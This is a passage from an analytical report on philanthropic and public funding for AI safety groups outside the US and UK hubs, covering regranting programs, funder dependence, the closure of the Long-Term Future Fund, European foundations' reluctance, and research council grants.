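Funders who look for grantees themselves start with people they know. According to Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, investigators often have close ties to other funders and grantees in their field. They must disclose friends, former employers, mentors and other connections, and Coefficient may remove them from an investigation. This sensibly guards against favoring friends, but it doesn't help a good group that no investigator has met.

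SFF also recruits evaluators through personal contacts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that Tallinn had invited him "along with a bunch of other nerds" and given him $200,000 to distribute. People like Aaronson may well find projects that a professional grantmaker would miss, but they will probably find them mostly among people they already know.

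In 2026 SFF asked nine outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. It has named four of them, all American, and three of those are in San Francisco or Berkeley. The nine organizations' opinions weren't binding, but applicants they already knew had an advantage.

Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* mentions talent scouts, rewards for people who refer successful founders, and pitch days with partner organizations. These could reach people Coefficient doesn't already know if it recruits scouts in places such as Nairobi and São Paulo, but if most of the scouts live in the Bay Area, they will mainly find more people there.

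Language is probably a bigger obstacle for policy groups than for technical ones. A program officer in California can read a machine-learning paper from Prague because it is almost certainly in English. CeSIA publishes partly in French and tries to influence French politics, so to assess its work the officer would have to read French, know which officials matter and judge whether they would have acted without CeSIA's influence. Translating CeSIA's statutes helps with the legal checks but not with this assessment.

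Funders can ask local people to assess a group. Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, told applicants to one open call that it would by default share their proposals with a few external advisors. A French civil servant might be better able to judge CeSIA than anyone in San Francisco, but the funder has to know whom to ask. When funders lack such advice, groups have a reason to write in English for an international audience, even if the people they want to persuade read another language.

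### How much groups depend on one funder

A group's dependence on its largest funder is the share of its yearly income that comes from that funder. Grant lists include only some of the payments and none of the incomes, so they can't provide a reliable percentage for CeSIA, SaferAI, ILINA, the KIRA Center in Germany or Pour Demain, a Swiss policy group. They can show the income below which SFF would provide more than half, which is twice the recommended grant if SFF pays it in full within a year.

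| Group and SFF round | Without matching | Matching pledge | SFF provides over half if total income is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CeSIA, 2026 | $145,000 | $53,000 | $396,000 |
| SaferAI, 2025 | $200,000 | $111,000 | $622,000 |
| ILINA, 2025 | $369,000 | $0 | $738,000 |
| Simon Institute, 2025 | $400,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| ILINA, 2026 | $121,000 | $459,000 | $1,160,000 |

A small policy or training group could plausibly have a budget in the range of these thresholds, so each of these groups may get most of its money from SFF, though this isn't certain for any of them. SFF may not be the largest funder either. The Simon Institute, for instance, also receives money from Astralis.

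KIRA and Pour Demain do not appear on SFF's 2025 list. KIRA has received money from the foundation behind the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin, which does not publish the sizes of its grants. KIRA could therefore depend heavily on a single domestic donor.

Matching makes it harder to predict how much a grantee will depend on a funder. If SFF matches ILINA's other donations one for one, ILINA has to raise $459,000 elsewhere to collect the whole pledge, and SFF would then provide at most 56% of its income. If SFF pays three dollars for every dollar from others, ILINA needs to raise only $153,000, and SFF's share could reach 79%. If ILINA finds no other donors, it gets only $121,000 from SFF, and that is its entire income.

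According to public figures, BlueDot, which is now a hub group, has raised $71 million in total. At least 36% of that came from Coefficient, which gave it $25.6 million in 2025. A newer or smaller group could easily get a higher share of its money from one funder, because a single grant can pay for its whole first year.

Counting funders can also make a group look more secure than it is. If a group has grants from both Coefficient and SFF, both may include Moskovitz's money, and the group would lose two funders at once if he stopped giving to both.

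Not all of this money is American. Tallinn is Estonian, and he provides about three quarters of what SFF recommended in 2026 for groups working outside the United States and Britain. Longview is British, though its clients may live elsewhere. Still, SFF warns that for-profit companies outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia may have to accept additional legal restrictions to satisfy American charity rules, even when the donor is Estonian.

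## Regranting and small-grant programs

A student group's request for $3,000 to run a series of meetups in Budapest is too small for the largest funders. An investigation by Coefficient would take about 20 hours of the students' time, and Manifund noted in 2025 that Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000. Regranting suits such requests because the individual or small committee holding the budget can approve them within days, without consulting the donor.

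### How a regrant works

Manifund's program is the easiest to follow because its proposals and grants are public. Each year Manifund chooses people who know the field, called regrantors, and in 2025 it gave each of them at least $100,000 to distribute. An applicant posts a proposal with a minimum and a target funding amount. A regrantor who likes it pledges money and often writes a comment explaining why. Once the pledges reach the minimum, the applicant signs an agreement and Manifund approves the project and sends the money, sometimes less than a week after the regrantor's recommendation. Regrantors can also approach people who haven't applied. Manifund asks large donors to add 5% for its running costs.

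Regranting helps people with no track record because a regrantor can rely on personal knowledge instead. A researcher in Nairobi may have no publications and no employer to vouch for her, but someone who has supervised her for three months knows how she works. If the grant is only $5,000, a mistake costs little. The regrantor's public comment also gives her something to show the next funder. In 2023 Evan Hubinger funded the research that became Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training. He had already mentored its founder, Jesse Hoogland. Hoogland told Manifund's Jesse Richardson that the public support probably helped him win later grants from SFF and others (*What makes a good "regrant"?*).

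Organizations outside the Bay Area and London have difficulty meeting regrantors. Manifund's first ten regrantors for 2025 included employees of Google DeepMind, METR, Apollo Research and Longview. Manifund wanted regrantors who covered different places, but its examples were the Bay Area, Washington, London and China. Anyone can post a proposal, and Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes plans to look for applicants more actively, perhaps by paying for referrals or building a database of everyone in AI safety.

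Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants made between April 2025 and June 2026, totaling $2.0 million, with a median of about $6,500. Projects whose titles or descriptions clearly place them outside the United States and Britain received about $160,000, or 8% of the total, of which $150,000 went to Lyptus Research in Sydney. The true share may be higher, since most entries don't give a location.

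Regrantors also have more freedom than most grantmakers, which creates conflicts of interest. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 of his regranting budget to a publishing project at his own center. Richardson thought the project was promising but a poor use of regranting, because a donor who wanted to support the center could have donated to it directly. Hendrycks disputed this, partly because the publication was only a couple of weeks old.

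### Amounts, speed and eligibility

The table gives the terms of the main programs at the start of November 2026.

| Program | Usual grant | Time to decide | Who can apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifund regrants | $5,000 to $50,000 | Days, if a regrantor is interested | Anyone, with a public proposal |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | People and projects outside 23 excluded countries |
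| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 2 weeks | Individuals moving into the field full-time, with the same exclusions |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 4 weeks | New projects and organizations, with the same exclusions |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $100,000 on Manifund | Not published | No open applications |
| Lightcone Commons | Not published | About 2 months planned for the first round | Individuals, companies and nonprofits, including foreign ones |
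| grantmaking.ai | $30,303 on average | Not published | Closed in July 2026 |
| Foresight nodes | $30,000 to $100,000 | About 3 months | Closed in October 2026; preferred members in San Francisco or Berlin |
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer | Individuals, new organizations and new projects |

SFF's Speculation Grants also let individuals approve money quickly, and the GTR fund in Berlin takes early-stage applications.

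BlueDot has grown fastest, from 17 grants in 2025 to more than 1,200 in the first ten months of 2026. Manifund counted 1,181 rapid grants, which averaged just under $3,000, and 95 career transition grants, which averaged about $59,000 and made up more than three fifths of the $9.15 million total. Those totals exclude the newer programs. By late November, BlueDot's *Grants* also listed $1.5 million for 19 seed grants and $803,000 for 11 grants to journalists and other media creators.

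The rules for BlueDot's Rapid Grants have also become more generous. At first BlueDot funded only participants and facilitators on its courses, and reimbursed them after they had spent the money. It later opened the program to its wider community and raised the limit to $10,000 (*We've given out $50,000 in Rapid Grants*). Recipients now get a lump sum, which helps students who can't afford to pay for a venue and wait to be reimbursed (*Rapid Grants*). The money can cover living costs, computing, events or travel, and recipients send a short report within 60 days of finishing. Applicants don't need to have taken a course, but those who have taken or taught one have a better chance, so organizers of a new group in Budapest would benefit from taking one before they apply.

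BlueDot can pay people in Hungary, Kenya and Brazil, but it can't send money to India or China. People living in India therefore have to look for funding elsewhere, and have probably received few if any of BlueDot's many small grants.

Career transition grants come with more conditions. Recipients of BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* must work full-time on the transition, send weekly updates and return any remaining money if they find a full-time job. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or a doctorate. The grant isn't a salary, and recipients are responsible for any tax.

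The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is harder to approach. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded it in 2023, and it has about one full-time employee. The fund has raised over $30 million and made more than 150 grants, but it doesn't publish a full list of them. Manifund suggests that applicants post a proposal on Manifund's site, where the fund made 28 grants worth $2.77 million in the first ten months of 2026. These are only a fraction of the fund's giving, so they don't show how much of its money goes outside the United States and Britain.

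Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, uses a version of SFF's S-process with 15 evaluators. Donors pay a 5% fee on top of their grants. Some invited people can also approve grants immediately and are reimbursed in the next round. Manifund reports that applications for the first round closed on 23 August and that recommendations were due around 23 October. As of 1 November, the organizers had published no results, although one applicant had announced a grant of $275,000. The organizers hope to hold a round every month, which would help small groups because SFF's process is much slower.

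The grantmaking.ai round is the best evidence of unmet demand. Anton Makiievskyi gave $1 million, 581 projects applied and 33 received money. Reviewers had endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. At the average grant size, funding them would have cost about $1.8 million more. Small projects worth funding are probably not scarce in general, though the published totals don't show where the applicants lived. As of the start of November, no second round was planned.

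The Foresight Institute's grants are slower and depend more on where the recipient works. Its 2026 call covered AI for science as well as safety, required recipients to publish all funded work open source, and strongly favored people who would work in person at its nodes in San Francisco or Berlin. A grantee already in Berlin gets a desk and colleagues as well as money. The preference didn't extend to members of the Cape Town node, which is only a community node.

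### The Long-Term Future Fund

For years the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the obvious place for someone without connections to apply. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports people trying to do the most good, started it in 2017. Anyone could apply at any time, with or without an organization. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. At its peak it made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth $5 million to $6 million.

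The Long-Term Future Fund was never very secure. In a funding appeal nearly three years later, one of its managers recalled serious talks in January 2022 about closing it and having another organization take over. EA Funds (2023) announced that the fund's chair, who had joined Open Philanthropy's staff, planned to step down because the two organizations wanted more separation. Open Philanthropy still offered $3.5 million to match other donations, and donors had claimed all of it by December 2023.

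In his appeal, the manager estimated that the fund needed well over $1 million a year to be useful, since $1 million paid for only about ten person-years of work. Most of the proposed replacements he had heard about in 2022 never materialized. In 2025 LTFF made 20 grants totaling $1.2 million, down more than three quarters from its earlier level. Lack of money doesn't seem to explain the drop, since the fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed in August 2026.

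The reasons in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* better explain the decision to close the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Other funders had started programs for small grants and career changes, so LTFF was less necessary than in 2017. Its part-time managers also had other work they thought more valuable, such as Habryka's Lightcone Commons. The departing lead, speaking for himself, doubted that the field's greatest need was more hours spent evaluating grants. He thought full-time grantmakers did too little research or organization-building to develop deep views of their own.

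He also complained about legal friction. Some of the grants that most excited him went to individuals, for-profit companies or projects close to policy, and these took a disproportionate amount of time and created risks for CEA. He found himself adjusting which grants he considered to suit what CEA could easily handle. This particularly affects people far from established organizations, such as the researcher in Nairobi, who needs a grant to an individual.

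The managers closed the fund instead of passing on its name because they believed donors had trusted them personally. They set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and gave about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds says the legally awkward grants remain within the new fund's scope and that it is working with CEA to make such grants easier.

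The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis. It keeps the features that made LTFF useful to outsiders: applications are always open, and grants usually range from $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. But $0.9 million would pay for only about 20 grants of LTFF's average size, so the fund is trying to raise more.

Manifund found no grants from the new fund in its public database on 1 November, nearly three months after the launch. The database listed no grants from any EA Funds program for July to September, so some grants may not have appeared yet. The fund has promised its first quarterly report before the end of 2026. Until then, applicants can't see how many grants it is making or whether any go to people outside the United States and Britain.

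The closure also affected donors. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities, explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that its fund for catastrophic risks had relied on LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, both of which are closing. Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the Transformative AI Fund.

### What happened after the first grant

Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) shows how little money a project may need to start. Jessica Pu Wang, a mathematician at RWTH Aachen, launched it in January 2026 and paid for it herself. Volunteers helped her run an online incubator for people entering the field, and after about two months a supporter on Manifund reported nearly 200 registrations for a launch event. In March, Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen gave SAIGE $5,000. Under SAIGE's proposal, a second phase with larger events depended on funding.

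SAIGE and Wang later received more support. The foundation behind the GTR fund lists SAIGE among its grantees but doesn't publish the amount, so one can't tell whether SAIGE now has enough money to employ people for long. Wang also has a 2026 fellowship from the Foresight Institute, and the institute's *Jessica Pu Wang* describes her plan for a residential program in Berlin. SAIGE was already running without the $5,000, so that money probably didn't determine whether it succeeded, but it was an early public endorsement from someone other funders know.

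SaferAI in France was further along when it received $100,000 from Adam Gleave in February 2025. Gleave knew of very few policy groups that had gained any traction in the EU, and he wrote that SaferAI couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy, which left it far fewer possible funders. Richardson was less convinced. He worried that the leaders were too inexperienced to manage rapid growth, and he noted that the group already had several backers. SFF recommended a grant to SaferAI later that year but listed none in 2026. The regrant helped SaferAI while other money was on the way, but didn't give it a dependable income.

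In April 2026, Joel Becker, whom Manifund had chosen as a regrantor while he worked at METR, gave Lyptus Research in Sydney $150,000 in bridge funding to keep it going until it could find more. People Becker trusted knew Lyptus's work despite its distance from Berkeley, and he wrote that colleagues had influenced his opinion "extremely heavily". An equally good group without those contacts might have had to wait for a stranger to read its proposal.

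Regrants are less useful to a larger organization in financial trouble. Apart Research runs hackathons and fellowships for people in more than 26 countries, so it is hard to classify as a hub or non-hub group. It had two full-time staff for much of 2023 and later grew to eight. In 2025 it announced that its funding would end in June and asked for $954,800. In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*, a forum user wondered whether it had lost a major grant and why it seemed to have no cash reserve.

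Four regrantors gave Apart $115,000, about 12% of the amount it sought. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — Total Funding Raised* (2026) puts the campaign's total at $619,921. Manifund recorded only $135,000, so most of the money presumably came through other channels. Apart reorganized, and in November 2025 it was still operating and inviting partners to commission hackathons. AI Safety Camp, which runs online, also had funding trouble. It froze a year's salary for three staff, lost its operations coordinator and warned that it might stop indefinitely without donations. It survived, and SFF recommended a grant to it in 2026.

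Manifund's favorite success is Timaeus, whose staff work in several countries. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in 2023, and it later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million grant. In its fundraising appeal *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund treats the $143,000 like a stake in a startup and calculates that it would now be worth $7.6 million, 53 times the original amount and more than Manifund's entire regranting budget to date.

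That calculation measures how much money later funders gave, which may differ greatly from how much good the research did. It also gives the first grant credit for a group that might have raised money anyway. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found its other funding without the regrants, but several months later. Successful groups are much easier to find than projects that closed quietly after spending $10,000, so cases like these can't show how often a small grant leads to a lasting organization.

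### The gap after a small grant

A small grant rarely pays for an organization's ordinary costs for long. BlueDot's largest rapid grant, $20,000, would cover less than two weeks of costs for the six-person group in the worked example. BlueDot's seed grants cover the first six to twelve months. The Transformative AI Fund will support existing organizations, mainly when they want to start something new.

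Suppose a group in Nairobi has spent its seed grant and needs $120,000 a year to keep two researchers and pay rent. It is no longer new, Longview seldom makes grants that small, and Project Tailwind's grants start at $200,000. SFF and Lightcone Commons could fund it, but it would have to compete in a new round each time. The group could propose a bigger plan to qualify for a bigger grant, but it might then hire people it can't keep. BlueDot offers to introduce seed grantees to Coefficient and Longview, which probably helps a group in Nairobi more than one whose staff already meet those funders socially.

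Eligibility rules block access to other funds. Mercor's fund covers researchers' time, access to AI models and conference travel, which are useful to small groups, but only in the United States and Britain. It pays the researcher's institution, so researchers without an institution can't apply, even in those two countries.

Some programs pay for people to come to San Francisco. BlueDot's Incubator Week brings prospective founders there for five days, covers their expenses and offers up to $200,000 if it backs their idea. BlueDot's *Programs* also lists the Deep Field Fellowship, which lasts eight weeks in early 2027 and includes flights, housing and food. For someone from São Paulo, this may be the cheapest way to meet the people who decide on larger grants. But that person may then move permanently, in which case the money helps staff a Californian organization.

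BlueDot doesn't appear to publish how many participants go home afterwards. The location in a funder's records is also a poor guide to where the work happens. Foresight lists Wang's fellowship under San Francisco, but the program she plans to build with its support is in Berlin.

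## European foundations and local donors

Many large European foundations fund work on AI, but they concentrate on harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination by automated systems. They appear to give very little to work on catastrophic risk. European money for that work comes mostly from newer donors, some of whom got rich in technology.

### What the established foundations pay for

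The European AI & Society Fund pools money from foundations to support work on AI in Europe. Its members include the Robert Bosch Foundation and Stiftung Mercator in Germany, the King Baudouin Foundation in Belgium and Fondation de France. According to the fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, it has awarded €13.6 million since 2020, and 18 partners recently pledged €10 million within 18 months. The fund puts its annual income at €5.5 million, up from €1.5 million at the start.

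Most of the grantees work on rights and social justice. The first 16, which shared €1.55 million, included anti-racism campaigners, a patients' forum and a network for undocumented migrants, according to the King Baudouin Foundation. More recent examples from the European AI & Society Fund include Homo Digitalis, which challenged AI surveillance of citizens and borders in Greece, and Novi Sindikat, which organized Croatian unions to get gig workers recognized as employees. Another grantee, FEMYSO, helped young Muslims track Islamophobia on social media and in language models.

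The European AI & Society Fund's *Strategy 2026-2030* names climate, labour and "our social fabric" as areas for targeted grants. Its *Call for proposals* offers €2 million in 2026, in grants of up to €150,000, for new ways of talking about data centres, jobs and young people's lives. Catastrophic risk is not among these priorities, and the fund probably spends almost nothing on it, though its members may support such work separately.

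The two fields overlap most on the EU's AI Act, which regulates both everyday uses of AI and the most powerful models. The European AI & Society Fund has made ten grants for work on implementing the Act, after a call that offered up to €60,000 for "social justice objectives". A catastrophic-risk group could apply to a call like this, but would have to propose something other than its usual work. It would also face heavy competition. In 2025 the fund chose 15 of the 325 proposals in its accountability call.

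Much of this "European" money is American. At least seven of the 17 partners that the European AI & Society Fund listed in early 2026 are American, including the Ford, MacArthur and Hewlett foundations. American philanthropies are also major funders of Current AI, a $400 million foundation for public-interest AI that France backed in February 2025. Fortune's *France tech companies and philanthropies back 400 million foundation* (2025) lists Ford, MacArthur, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Omidyar Network's AI Collaborative as its main philanthropic funders. Current AI reflects the French government's wish to talk about AI's opportunities as well as its risks. France therefore attracted large American gifts for AI, but for a purpose that does little to help groups like CeSIA.

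European digital-rights groups, like AI safety groups, depend on a few funders, though the funders are different. In 2023 two thirds of the fund's grantees also received money from at least one of its member foundations, and grantees relied especially on Open Society, Bosch and Luminate for core funding. Several grantees were worried because some of these foundations were reviewing their strategies.

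### Why the foundations hold back

The best evidence on why European foundations hesitate to fund AI safety is old and indirect. For its 2023 review, the European AI & Society Fund interviewed 11 European foundations that hadn't joined it and researched 32 others. The interviews were about AI and society in general. A foundation that hesitated to fund work on biased algorithms would presumably hesitate even more to fund work on extinction risk, but its reasons might be different.

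Most of the foundations described their work as supporting democracy. The fund connects this to Europe's experience of Nazism and the Second World War. At one foundation that works with young migrants, a program manager wanted to fund work on technology and extremism, but the leadership feared that the foundation would "dilute" its work or "get side-tracked". Legal and institutional constraints also make many foundations slow to change.

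However, a broad mission can be interpreted to include new causes. Several foundations began funding AI work because they decided that AI affected democracy. The same argument could cover a small group using advanced AI to seize power, a danger that concerns people in AI safety. Charters therefore explain why foundations don't start with catastrophic risk better than they explain why foundations already funding AI work avoid it.

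Regional limits on foundation giving explain less. The fund's grantees in Spain and Poland struggled to find foundations that would support work there, and publishing in local languages made it harder for them to become known. Germany had many more willing foundations. A rule that money must stay in Germany would stop a foundation from funding a group in Warsaw, but not from funding the KIRA Center or Safe AI Germany.

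Foundations' caution about technical subjects is well documented. At one foundation, a trustee had directed some money to two conferences on AI, but the staff saw the field as "too complicated", "too technical" and "too far away from their expertise". A program manager at another foundation had no AI background either and planned to hire outside experts. The fund argues that foundations don't need computer scientists to understand how technology affects society. That argument is more convincing for welfare algorithms than for, say, a proposal to detect deception inside a language model. The foundations that have joined the fund have overcome much of this anxiety, but their joint grants still leave out catastrophic risk, so something else must be holding them back.

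One likely reason is doubt about the risk, or at least about the people who talk about it. In *Turning the tide on AI* (2025), Catherine Miller, then director of the European AI & Society Fund, responded to OpenAI's claim that it knew how to build artificial general intelligence by urging readers to treat "such prophesies with caution". She wanted to spend money on enforcing existing laws and addressing AI's harm to people and the climate. In *Shaping the AI debate* (2026), the fund observed that Anthropic had raised its valuation while warning that its Mythos model could upend nations' economies and security. In the fund's view, such claims give companies money and the power to decide how AI develops.

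The fund is right that a company can profit from warning about AI, but a profitable warning can still be true. Some groups in this field take a more moderate view. AlgorithmWatch, an established European digital-rights group, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus, because highly capable models already need urgent regulation. A foundation with this view might well pay for safety testing or incident reporting, especially if the applicant didn't mention superintelligence.

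Dislike of effective altruism also plays some part. This movement, which tries to work out, often by calculation, how to do the most good, supplied many of AI safety's early donors and staff. In the 2023 review, the fund complained that a "flood of Silicon Valley money" into the movement had helped spread the idea of AI as an existential risk. It also objected that technology donors often directed their foundations personally, with fewer checks than older foundations have. Its example was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, which it described as largely financed by Elon Musk's foundation. The fund feared policymakers would mistake the institute's position for that of civil society as a whole.

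The fund makes these complaints itself and doesn't attribute them to the 11 foundations it interviewed. It seems to object to particular donors and ideas rather than to technology money in general. It found that most new foundations built on technology wealth had little contact with Europe's older ones, but it named Luminate and the Omidyar Network, which draw on the fortune of eBay's founder, as exceptions. Luminate and an Omidyar initiative are both members of the fund.

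AI safety's culture may put off even foundations that don't object to any donor. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field's origins to transhumanists, who welcome a "post-human" future, and to online communities devoted to improving rational thinking. They think this history partly explains criticism that the field is a "near-monoculture". They also point out that nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen, whereas an environmental funder can measure water quality or wildlife. This may be awkward for a program officer who has to report results to trustees, although none of the foundations in the fund's review raised it.

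Another possible reason is that American donors already pay for this work, though the fund's review doesn't report any foundation giving this reason. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites Open Philanthropy's $336 million for AI safety, but as evidence of how urgent the danger is to people who believe in superintelligence. A European foundation that made this argument would be right about the field's total funding but probably wrong about groups in its own country. For example, SFF's 2026 list contains just one French recipient, CeSIA.

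The most plausible reason foundations that already work on AI are reluctant to fund AI safety is that they have a settled idea of their mission and distrust the case for catastrophic risk. For the many other foundations, unfamiliarity with the field is probably more important. Unfamiliarity would be easier to change, since the fund found that a foundation usually enters the field because one trustee or program manager pushes for it.

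### Donors who do fund this work

Three European funders have committed substantial sums. Manifund gives these details, current to 1 November 2026.

| | Macroscopic | Astralis | GTR AI Safety Fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Switzerland | Britain and Sweden | Berlin |
| Plans | Up to $100M in 2026, across all its causes | About $100M "mobilized" by the end of 2026 | €50M over three to seven years from September 2026 |
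| AI priorities | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems | Safety and governance in Asia and Europe | Loss of control, cybersecurity, weapons, concentration of power, international agreements |
| Applications | By email, but most get no reply | No unsolicited requests | Open all year |

Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum, and much of it may not go to AI safety grants, since it covers investments as well as grants, and animal welfare as well as AI, according to Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*. In 2025 the organization gave about $30 million in grants, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Past recipients include New York University's program on minds and ethics, the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Institute for Law & AI. Under an earlier name, it also promised $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million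 to Carnegie Mellon University, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* (2023). Several of these recipients are American or British, so a Swiss funder doesn't necessarily fund Swiss or even continental European groups.

Macroscopic also invested in two early funding rounds of Anthropic. It had about $200 million in assets in 2022, enough for only two years of spending at the 2026 ceiling, so its assets have presumably grown since. If it still has its Anthropic shares, they may account for much of that growth, and a fall in AI company valuations could then reduce its grants. The shares would also give it a financial interest in a company that its governance grantees may want to regulate. Coefficient tries to avoid this conflict by giving away its equity in AI companies by default.

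Astralis is the best fit for groups outside the hubs. Its grantees include the Simon Institute in Geneva, the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the European team at the Institute for Law & AI, according to Manifund. In its first 18 months, Astralis raised and spent more than $30 million on more than 15 grantees. That averages roughly $2 million each, about ten times what SFF recommended for CeSIA in 2026. According to an August 2026 job posting, Astralis had "mobilized" over $60 million that year and aimed for about $100 million. It separately set a goal of $100 million in grants for 2027, so the mobilized money may include donations that it hasn't yet passed on.

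Astralis accepts no donations from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and parties active in AI policy. It has well over a dozen donors in several countries, and none of them is dominant. Its grantees are therefore less vulnerable to one person's change of mind than they would be with a single rich donor, but they still depend on one small team to select them.

The GTR fund is smaller but easier to approach. Jan Beckers, founder of the investment firm BIT Capital, and his sister Lisa set up the foundation behind it in 2023. Its grantees so far include Apollo Research, the KIRA Center, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and Safe AI Germany. Its €50 million comes to €7–17 million a year, depending on how fast the fund spends it. Even the lower figure exceeds the annual income of the European AI & Society Fund, which comes from 18 partners.

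Taken at face value, the three funders' plans for 2026 total about $210 million, if GTR spends the roughly $10 million that Manifund expects. Europeans therefore do fund AI safety, though Europe's older foundations are largely absent from these plans. Beckers is a technology investor, and Macroscopic has profited or may yet profit from AI. Astralis doesn't publicly identify all of its donors, but its homepage quotes Beckers, so he may be supporting two of the three funders. Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of SFF, is another European with a technology fortune.

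These donors make European groups less dependent on American funding, but they offer less protection against a crash in technology shares, which could hurt donors in Berlin and California at the same time.

### The Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, combines these sources. Its income in 2025 was €5.58 million, about what the European AI & Society Fund takes in each year for all its grantees. According to CFG's *Funding principles*, its seed money came from the Tanka Foundation and from the Dreamery Foundation of Steven Schuurman, who co-founded CFG and, earlier, the software company Elastic. The seed money covers CFG's baseline costs for its first five years. The Powoki Foundation also gives general support.

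Other funders pay for particular programs. They include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Britain's ARIA, an American climate fund and ACX Grants, which works with Manifund. Coefficient often pays its grantees through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so the foundation's support may come from Moskovitz and Tuna, but it also handles money for many other donors.

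This division gives CFG an advantage over the invented group in the worked example, which won project grants but nearly ran out of money for rent. CFG's project funders can pay for research while the seed money covers the office. CFG also benefits from working on several technologies, because donors interested in climate can help fund an organization that also works on AI, which a group concerned only with AI would find hard to copy.

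If the American program funders left, CFG would have to cut projects, but it could keep its core staff until the seed money ran out. Losing its European core funders could be worse, because CFG would still owe work to its project funders and have less money for management and rent. Even without a sudden loss, CFG has to replace the seed money after five years, and project grants are a poor substitute. CFG says it is seeking more support from foundations, research agencies and public institutions. It also has to explain its donors to a political audience. It acknowledges that Dreamery has backed pro-climate and pro-European parties, while CFG itself accepts no money from political parties.

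### Local donors elsewhere

None of the 13 funders profiled in Manifund's bulletin is based in Asia, Africa or Latin America. The bulletin concentrates on funders already active in AI safety, so it could easily miss a family foundation in Tokyo or a business owner in São Paulo who makes a few grants privately. The list is weak evidence that local donors don't exist, but it suggests a new group would have trouble finding them.

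Singapore has an active AI safety organization, but its known philanthropic funders, SFF and Astralis, are both based elsewhere. Local donors would be especially valuable in India, because their gifts wouldn't be subject to the country's controls on foreign contributions. But local donors may not be independent of the technology industry, particularly in a city like Bengaluru.

Donation platforms offer another way to raise money locally. Effektiv Spenden in Germany collects gifts from individuals and passes them to charities it recommends. Donors can usually deduct these gifts from their taxable income, which is often harder when they give directly to a charity abroad. CFG already receives program money through the American arm of Giving What We Can. Such platforms could eventually give a group hundreds of small supporters instead of one large one, but donors tend to rely on the platform's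 recommendations, so a little-known group would first have to persuade its researchers, as it would a foundation's staff.

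## Research councils and public science grants

Public research agencies offer AI safety groups money that doesn't depend on the price of technology shares. Most of it goes to universities, and much of what agencies call safe or trustworthy AI has little to do with catastrophic risk. The clearest exception is Britain's Alignment Project, which announced £27 million for 60 projects in February 2026. Companies and philanthropists supplied part of that money. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which runs the project, now thinks a second round in 2026 is unlikely.

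### Why universities get most of the money

A research agency wants evidence that applicants can do the research and account for the money. A university can show a professor's publications, an accounts office and enough cash to pay salaries until the agency reimburses it. A four-person nonprofit may have equally good researchers but no publication record, accounts office or cash reserve, so it is at a disadvantage even when the rules let it apply.

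The Alignment Project's rules are fairly generous. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), registered nonprofits from any country could apply, and grants covered 100% of eligible costs, including a share of rent and administration. But the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organization for the whole grant period, which excluded independent researchers and most doctoral students. UK AISI also checked each applicant's financial viability and required an audit trail for staff time.

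UK AISI normally paid grants monthly in arrears, after recipients reported on their milestones. A nonprofit with a £300,000 grant for a year's work would spend about £25,000 a month, so if each payment arrived a month after the claim, it would need about £50,000 of its own to cover costs before the first payment. UK AISI would consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

The rules also excluded lobbying and the training of project staff. CeSIA could have proposed a study, but not its campaign for international limits on AI. Small groups could get around the employment rule because a host could bring in outside collaborators as consultants. The host then received all the money and took responsibility for the consultants.

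### European Research Council grants

The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of individual scientists, lets researchers choose their own subject and judges proposals on scientific merit. Applicants can have any nationality, but they need a host institution in the EU or an associated country such as Norway, Switzerland or Britain. The host can be a nonprofit research institute. In practice, applicants with strong publication records do better, which favors people with academic careers.

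An ERC Starting Grant, for researchers in the years after their doctorate, is normally worth up to €1.5 million over five years. The limits for more senior researchers are €2 million and €2.5 million. In the 2025 Starting Grant competition, the ERC funded 478 of 3,928 proposals, or 12%. Applications closed in mid-October 2024 and the results came out in early September 2025, nearly eleven months later. Winners then had to sign a grant agreement before receiving an advance.

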